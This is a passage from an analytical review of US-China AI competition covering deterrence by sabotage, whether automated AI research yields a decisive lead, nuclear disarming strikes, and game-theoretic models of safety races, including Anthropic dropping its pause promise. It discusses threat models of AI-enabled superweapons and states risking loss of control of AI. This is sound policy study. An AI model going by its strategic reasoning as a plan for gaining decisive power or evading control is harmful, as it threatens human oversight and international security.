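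Restrictions on weapons avoid some of these problems. An "active shield" is a weapon that works only in response to an attack, or one that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. An automatic penalty would go further, for instance by cutting power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. Either side would have a motive to fool the sensors, though a weapon that only has to detect its own location would be harder to fool than one that has to determine who started a war. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

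Some of their other measures could start soon. Developers could write respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert action. Such laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined significant armed conflict partly as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so an AI-directed first strike that used no soldiers and ended in a day might not count. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States was close to having them.

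None of these steps would reassure a government that was certain it would be at America's mercy. Patell and Guest are more hopeful because real governments are uncertain. In their model, a rival should refrain from attacking as long as

p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that it will suffer trampling, c is what a preventive war would cost it, and V is what it would lose to trampling. If c is 10 and V is 100, the threshold is 10%. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that it would then trample China. The total risk is 15%, so they attack. If restraint halves the last figure to 30%, the risk falls to 7.5% and they wait.

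This is a good argument for modest measures now, but their effect may not last. If Chinese leaders later became 90% sure that the United States would get the advantage, the risk would rise to 13.5%, and the same measures would no longer be enough. Restraint would then have to become more convincing just as automated research brought the breakthrough closer. Patell and Guest point out that restraint need not last forever, because a rival may expect to catch up eventually.

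### The dispute over hardened data centres

MAIM's defenders see a danger in the protective measures that the RAND analysts recommend. The deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relies on sabotage, so shielding a project weakens the deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja went too far in treating fortification as proof of belligerence, but a project that is both hardened and opaque could well frighten a rival, whatever its owner intended.

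The Cold War comparison is incomplete. Mazarr wants resilience to do for AI what secure retaliatory forces did for nuclear peace. But while a submarine that survives an attack lets its owner punish the attacker, a surviving data centre may also let its owner finish the project that the attacker feared. Protection also takes time to build, and a rival that saw the work in progress might strike before it was complete.

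A state can make its data centres harder to sabotage without shutting out inspectors, for example by keeping spare transformers, strengthening walls and using several separate sites. Hiding a data centre prevents inspection and leaves rivals to imagine the worst. Mazarr recommends both concealment and transparency, which are hard to combine. A government that hardened its data centres openly and let inspectors in would get much of the protection while alarming its rivals less.

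Mazarr also doubts that there is much of a deterrent to lose because, he argues, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But a saboteur might need to reach only the few sites where a laboratory was automating its research, and protecting those sites would worry a rival most. The rival can tolerate that protection if the research will produce gradual gains that others can match, but if it could produce a decisive strategic advantage, the rival may see the protection as a sign that its last chance to act is disappearing.

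## Would the first state to automate AI research gain a decisive lead?

Every motive for racing or attacking depends on how much the first state to automate AI research would gain. Its lead would be decisive only if automation made research much faster, the state pulled away before rivals could copy or steal its work, and the resulting AI enabled it to overcome even a country with nuclear weapons.

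### What decides whether progress speeds up

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but ideas get harder to find and researchers who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out an equation that captures these effects:

speed of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the AI software, C is the computing power available for research, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the speed of research if λ is 1, but increases it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger.

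The table below uses a λ of 0.5, in line with the square-root rule in Parrack's estimates, and an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

| β | Time for the tenth doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 months | Accelerates |
| 0.5 | 12 months | Stays steady |
| 0.7 | 42 months | Slows down |

A fairly small difference in β separates an explosion from a slowdown. Ord warns that measurements of AI ability are too rough to show which case applies in the real world. A year or two of fast progress would be some evidence of an explosion, but not proof.

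Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has produced strong enough evidence for a claim as extraordinary as this hypothesis. Rapid growth often flattens out. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but United Nations projections from 2019 have it levelling off at about 11 billion. Research also tends to yield less over time. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the usual pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

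The chip example is a weaker objection than it looks. Chip capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. If the chips had been doing the research, a tiny share of that gain would have been enough for an eighteenfold rise in effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar comparison for AI software and finds that the software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In that model, the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce far better ones within months, even without new chips.

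Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for making more chips. Making more chips is the most likely route but also the slowest, because it requires building factories, which a rival could see. Software alone has the lowest odds, but acceleration by that route would leave rivals the least time to respond.

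### Limits on the speed of an explosion

In the accelerating version of the equation, A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time to complete one loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks quickly towards zero. He thinks this very unlikely, because some steps, such as training a new model, will always take some minimum time. He finds it more plausible that progress would speed up to machine pace, continue at that faster but steady rate of growth, and eventually level off.

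A minimum generation time would limit the leader's advantage. In the earlier example, each generation of models took half as long to build as the one before, and six generations took a little under two years. If no generation can take less than three months, the six take 30 months. A rival that started a year later has finished two generations by then, so the leader is four ahead instead of more than five. The gap stays at four if both keep building a generation every three months. If progress then levels off at a point both can reach, the rival eventually catches up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

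Extra researchers also help only as far as they can divide the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI researchers face the same limit, and copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

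Trammell still thinks automation will probably cause a technological explosion. The timing depends on how quickly laboratories get better at dividing research among many AI workers, and hardly anyone has measured that rate of improvement. If they improve too slowly, automation would raise the growth rate, but the rate would not keep rising.

In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite in the model within six years. Rivals would have years of warning in that case, though most of the gains from this kind of growth come in the final months.

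### How a three-month lead could grow

Progress doesn't have to explode to produce a large lead. Ord points out that if automation simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and keeps up that pace for six months, while its rival continues as before. The leader gets through 60 months of ordinary research and the rival gets through 6. The lead becomes:

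3 + 60 − 6 = 57 months

That is nearly five years of research at the old pace. The result changes a great deal if the rival can respond.

| What the rival does | Lead after six months, in months of ordinary research |
|---|---|
| Continues at the old pace | 57 |
| Automates its own research three months after the leader | 30 |
| Steals the leader's latest model after five months, with far fewer chips | About 5 |
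| Steals the same model, with as many chips as the leader | 0 |

In the second case the rival is still three calendar months behind, but that gap now amounts to two and a half years of research. The third case uses Parrack's figure of 1.9 for the research speedup an American laboratory gets from its extra chips.

A tenfold speed-up is a strong assumption. If research speed grows with the square root of research effort, a tenfold speed-up requires a hundred times the effort, while a doubling, like the one METR found at Anthropic, requires only four times the effort. A severalfold speed-up looks likely once AI replaces human researchers, but nobody has yet shown one close to tenfold.

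### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This gives a rough idea of the gap because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average gap of four months between the two types of model since January 2026.

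The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

These figures describe released models, which may be a poor guide to a race in automated research. A laboratory can use its best model internally for months before selling it, and the models used for research matter most here. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one. Benchmarks may also miss some advantages. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

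A gap of the same number of months also represents a larger lead when progress is faster. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR concluded, the company now makes as much progress in three months as it did in six a year earlier. The gap could widen further if a laboratory kept its automated researchers to itself, since Chinese developers could then no longer train their own models on those systems' answers.

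A rival could still try to catch up by stealing the leader's models. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived, citing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and the policy researcher Helen Toner. But if research moved at ten times the normal pace, a model stolen a month ago would already be behind by ten months of progress at the old pace. Just to keep level, the rival would need lasting access to the laboratory, through an insider or an undetected breach.

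A single theft could still change the race. A rival that stole the model doing the research would have the same automated researchers, and its own work would speed up at once. How fast the gap reopened would then depend largely on how many chips each side had. The leader's chances of pulling away therefore depend more on its security and chip supply than on its first three months.

### Why a disarming strike may stay out of reach

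Even a lead of several years would be decisive only if it could overcome nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it couldn't. Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's army before it could threaten its enemy's population. A nuclear power can threaten the population without defeating the army, so North Korea is quite secure against invasion despite having a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population. Even huge economic growth from AI would not let the United States conquer North Korea safely.

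To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them in flight. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly.

Destroying all of a state's hidden weapons would be difficult even with a very high chance of destroying each one. Suppose the defender has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% it rises to about 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one weapon survives. A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

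A leader who ordered a disarming strike would risk the country's cities without knowing the real odds of success. Engineers improve a complicated system such as air traffic control by watching it run every day, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. AGI could build better simulations, but they would rest on assumptions that nobody could check. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the odds under those conditions.

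The defender can also make itself unpredictable. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict the result, because the necessary information isn't available outside the room. Decoys also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer if the defender uses enough deception.

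A cyberattack could stop the order to launch without destroying any missiles. Fearon argues that nuclear forces can guard against this by disconnecting more of their systems from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper for the messages they still have to send. Any damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would need to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

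### Why missile defence may not be enough

Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely than a disarming strike. Attackers can use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably and send large numbers of decoys with them. They can also program missiles before launch to need no further instructions, which leaves no signal for an AI system to take over.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders every year, and a government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into a rival's cities in the same way. It could also send nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines to major ports. Concern about American missile defence appears to be one reason Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. These alternatives would be dangerous to everyone, but they would preserve the threat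 of retaliation.

The weakness in Fearon's argument is timing. He accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, but expects the threatened state to respond. New submarines take years to build, while an intelligence explosion might last months. However, the attacker would also need time to manufacture the sensors and interceptors its AI had designed. The dangerous case is a breakthrough that needs little new hardware, such as a way to find submarines with existing sensors.

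### The superweapons argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are much less confident that nuclear deterrence would hold. They see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research, which could let its owner look for many possible superweapons at once. They suggest that a nation with sole possession of it might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

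The table sets some possible breakthroughs, including several of theirs, against the countermeasures in Fearon's chapter.

| Possible breakthrough | Effect on a nuclear deterrent | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A "transparent ocean" | Reveals submarines | Move missile submarines to large inland lakes |
| Tracking of mobile launchers | Exposes weapons on land | Decoys and bombs hidden elsewhere |
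| A complete missile shield | Stops missiles from getting through | Smuggled bombs and undersea vehicles |
| Cyberattack on command systems | Blocks the order to launch | Disconnected systems and printed codes |
| Control over leaders' minds | Removes the will to retaliate | None |

Fearon's answers are good, but a defender would need several of them in place at once. If an attacker managed both to find submarines and to track launchers in the same year, the defender would have much less left to retaliate with than if the attacker had managed only one. Fearon admits he has no answer to mind control, although he regards it as fanciful.

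Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a lesser advantage, which they call "subnuclear dominance". A state might gain far better drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a rival's critical infrastructure, while the rival's nuclear weapons still worked. This is the most plausible military advantage from automated research, because it doesn't require a perfect first strike.

The value of such dominance depends on what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can still win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. A state facing conquest would bid very high, so even a badly outmatched nuclear power could probably avoid being conquered. It would have more trouble protecting distant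 interests. For example, Fearon thinks AGI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

A lead of this kind would be large but not decisive. Working nuclear deterrents would limit the shift in power and keep war highly destructive, as long as leaders trusted the deterrents. Both effects favour peace in the worked example.

### Can anyone say what superintelligence could not do?

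A broader objection is that Fearon's list of countermeasures covers only attacks people can imagine. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" among their possible superweapons. Rendall and colleagues say that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A gorilla could correctly observe that humans are slow and weak and still not foresee rifles.

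Fearon anticipates this objection and calls it "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are endless threats and no defence against any of them, which makes policy impossible to discuss. He prefers to begin with what it probably couldn't do, such as predict a private coin toss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

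Fearon's limits are real, and they make each particular plan for a disarming strike look doubtful. They can't rule out a method that avoids them altogether, and the chance of one presumably rises with the size of the intelligence explosion. But being unable to rule one out doesn't make it likely or help a defence ministry estimate the odds. A decisive advantage over another nuclear power therefore looks unlikely if progress speeds up severalfold and then levels off, and much harder to dismiss if AI moves far beyond human ability within a few months.

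The objection is also a poor argument for racing. Fearon points out that if superintelligence gave its owner godlike power, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Anyone who takes the comparison with gorillas seriously has a reason to want every country, including their own, to stop.

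## Does competition make states cut safety?

A government that wants every country to stop may still continue if it expects its rival to continue, and it may skip safety work to keep up. Several researchers have modelled this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Competition can lead cautious players to take risks that all of them would rather avoid, but whether it does depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks the race is.

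### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

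A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If µ and e both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an incentive to cut safety. When both start at complete safety, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The added risk of disaster subtracts only 0.005, because the team would have won half the time anyway. The other team has the same incentive. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain and loss from a further cut of 0.01 are both 0.005, so both teams stop there. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but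 half of all victories now end in disaster.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
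|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when µ is higher, meaning that skill matters more relative to risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

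In this model, teams that know more about each other's capabilities and their own run a more dangerous race, partly because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to gamble. When every team knows all capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival, with enmity at 1, therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's case, since a state that knows it has a large lead can take more precautions. It counts against Kreps's hope that openness would make the race less dangerous.

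### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose once and can't react to each other. Real competitors can watch each other and adjust, which changes the value of information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Every advance in the leading technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once that risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops too.

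If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster. Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, both firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or never stop, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make stopping less likely, because each firm may prefer to wait and see the other stop first. Detection must then become faster still for both firms to stop.

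*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can also slow down, pause and start again. It assumes that safety research advances at a fixed rate and that disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of that research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think both models might apply to the United States and China.

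These results are compatible with the earlier one because they concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that knowing whether a rival has slowed down makes it safer. Inspectors could in principle provide the safer kind of information by confirming that a large training run had stopped, without revealing how good the host's models were.

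### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Whether two states can agree to slow down depends partly on which game they are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), covers two such games with one simple model. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of reaching AGI first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

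In this example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, and a catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 20. If leaders think acceleration carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, c is 1. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| 5% chance of catastrophe | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States in either case, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

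Now suppose leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, which makes c equal to 3.

| 15% chance of catastrophe | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If its rival holds back, a country now gets 5 by racing and 6 by holding back too, so neither country wants to break a mutual halt. But if its rival races, a country gets 1 by holding back and 3 by racing, so a mutual race is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman think the superpowers face this trust dilemma.

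Once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In this example the threshold is 2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of catastrophe. The confidence required is 2 divided by c, so a country needs less trust in its rival when catastrophe is more likely. It must be at least 67% sure of its rival's restraint at a 15% chance of catastrophe, 40% sure at 25%, and 20% sure at 50%.

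But fear makes no difference once a country is certain that its rival will race. In both tables, racing against a racing rival is worth 2 more than holding back, however large c becomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly concludes that players may race undeterred no matter how large the shared catastrophe is.

In the RAND model, this follows from the assumption that one reckless project is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two were more dangerous. In the example, a state would do better to hold back even against a racing rival if a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. That seems possible, since either of two hurried projects could lose control of its AI, but nobody has measured the difference.

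### Restraint as AGI comes closer

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Restraint can be stable in this race, even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that those returns are better at the baseline pace.

In the example with a 5% chance of catastrophe, a country gains 1 by racing against a restrained rival. Suppose each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than racing would. The required advantage rises to 1 per round if the chance is 50%, and to 9 if it is 90%. Interim profits matter less as AGI gets closer, so the approach of automated AI research could undermine restraint that had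 lasted for years.

When countries can respond to each other's choices, each can also deter the other from cheating by threatening to race permanently. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual restraint benefits both countries more in the meantime than a mutual race. Each country must also be able to detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's restraint.

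*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic about repeated play. In its model, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. Only the accumulating danger of misuse, misalignment, and proliferation creates conditions for cooperation.

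The disagreement with Abraham and colleagues matters because diplomats often hope that rivals will learn to cooperate through long experience. Repeated dealings deter a state from cheating only while its victim can still punish it. A weapon that disarmed the victim would remove that deterrent, so diplomats have the least reason for this hope if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

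In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be much larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues had not considered a catastrophe worse than the most feared rival's victory.

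Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses. It helps less when σ, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, is high. For two evenly matched states, the formulas in the paper give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A mutual race is unstable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
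| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each state pauses regardless of what the other does, an outcome the RAND model rules out. Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both make a pause easier to sustain.

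Roussel and colleagues also describe a case they call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard exploits the pause. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides took the same precautions. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader chooses safety because it is so likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees no other chance of winning. Critics of an American pause fear that China would exploit it in this way. In the model, the laggard pauses too once it thinks the catastrophe is bad enough.

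The 15% figure is a judgement based on expert surveys, including one in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters. A larger problem is that the pause in this model is temporary, and one side eventually wins safely. Both states therefore keep some hope of winning, which they would lose for decades under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The result supports a coordinated pause for safety research more directly than it supports a long ban.

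The outcome also depends on how leaders see the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing expert statements, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Most of their evidence comes from the West, and leaders don't necessarily prioritize what their voters fear. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some Cold War Americans preferred being "dead" to being "Red". A leader who thinks that way sets C close to zero and races.

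### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The best evidence of how competition affects real decisions comes from companies. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

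Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It has promised to follow those recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

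Anthropic's (2026) announcement also gave reasons other than competition. It said that the company's tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". But a company with no rivals could have waited until such security existed, so competition still explains much of why the old promise had become so hard to keep.

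The episode is weaker evidence that Anthropic actually cut corners on safety. The company dropped a promise about the future, and said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone while others raced ahead. It kept its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The original policy had also spread, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within months. Rivals may copy a precaution that burdens them little, even if none of them would adopt a more burdensome one alone.

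Anthropic's conditional commitments look more like moves in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. So do remarks made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, which Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. A general preference for a mutual pause would prove little, because players in a prisoner's dilemma have it too. The two games differ in whether a company would hold back once its rivals had done so, and no leading laboratory has yet faced that test.

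### From companies to governments

States are hard to compare with companies. No authority can impose the same rule on the United States and China, as the American government could on Anthropic and its American rivals. A company that falls behind can quickly lose customers and investors, whereas a nuclear power can probably survive coming second. Governments can also sabotage or attack a rival's project. Anthropic's decision therefore can't show how a president would weigh the danger of losing control of AI against that of Chinese dominance.

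Sincere concern about safety may not be enough to keep a developer to a costly promise. If a government leaves safety to its companies, competition among them largely determines how careful the country is. Even without an agreement with China, the United States could relieve some of the competitive pressure by holding all its laboratories to the same rules.

Most of the direct evidence about governments consists of politicians' statements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements by American politicians who use competition with China to argue against restraint. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But politicians who already dislike regulation may cite China only because it helps their case.

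Governments also don't always act on their fear of falling behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, who judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. Yet Roussel and colleagues note that in October 2023 the same administration required developers to share safety test results with the government. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race, but it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

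### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The payoff tables give China the same incentives as the United States, but its government may want something different from AI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

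Chinese policy seems to put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development strongly oriented toward applications. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI policies, describes coordinated Chinese investment in research, computing, manufacturing and deployment, and notes that China installs a large share of the world's industrial robots. Spending totals can't show how much of this effort is aimed at superintelligence, partly because China's state-backed finance is not directly comparable with private investment elsewhere.

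Other evidence suggests that China may be pursuing superintelligence. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites reports that the Bank of China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment and that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but not that the state has made it a national goal. The travel warning is more worrying because it comes from the state, but a government might give the same advice to protect ordinary commercial secrets.

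On balance, the public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence while the government cares more about AI applications. This evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and Chinese priorities could change quickly if leaders came to believe that the first superintelligence would decide the balance of power.

The difference affects which game the two countries are playing. Suppose China could gain more than the United States from applying AI that someone else had built first, so that coming second is worth 6 to China instead of 2, with the other figures unchanged. China would then prefer to match the other side's restraint if it put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, while the United States would do so only above 10%. At 7%, the United States would race even if China held back, so China would do better to race too.

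## Could a rival see the threshold coming and stop it?

To stop a rival's AI project by sabotage or open attack, a government has to find out in time how far the project has got, know at what point to act, and have a way to set the rival back far enough to matter. MAIM's threats depend on all three. The danger of preventive attack also depends on them, because a state that expects no clear warning may have to choose between attacking early on thin evidence and not attacking at all.

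### What outsiders can see

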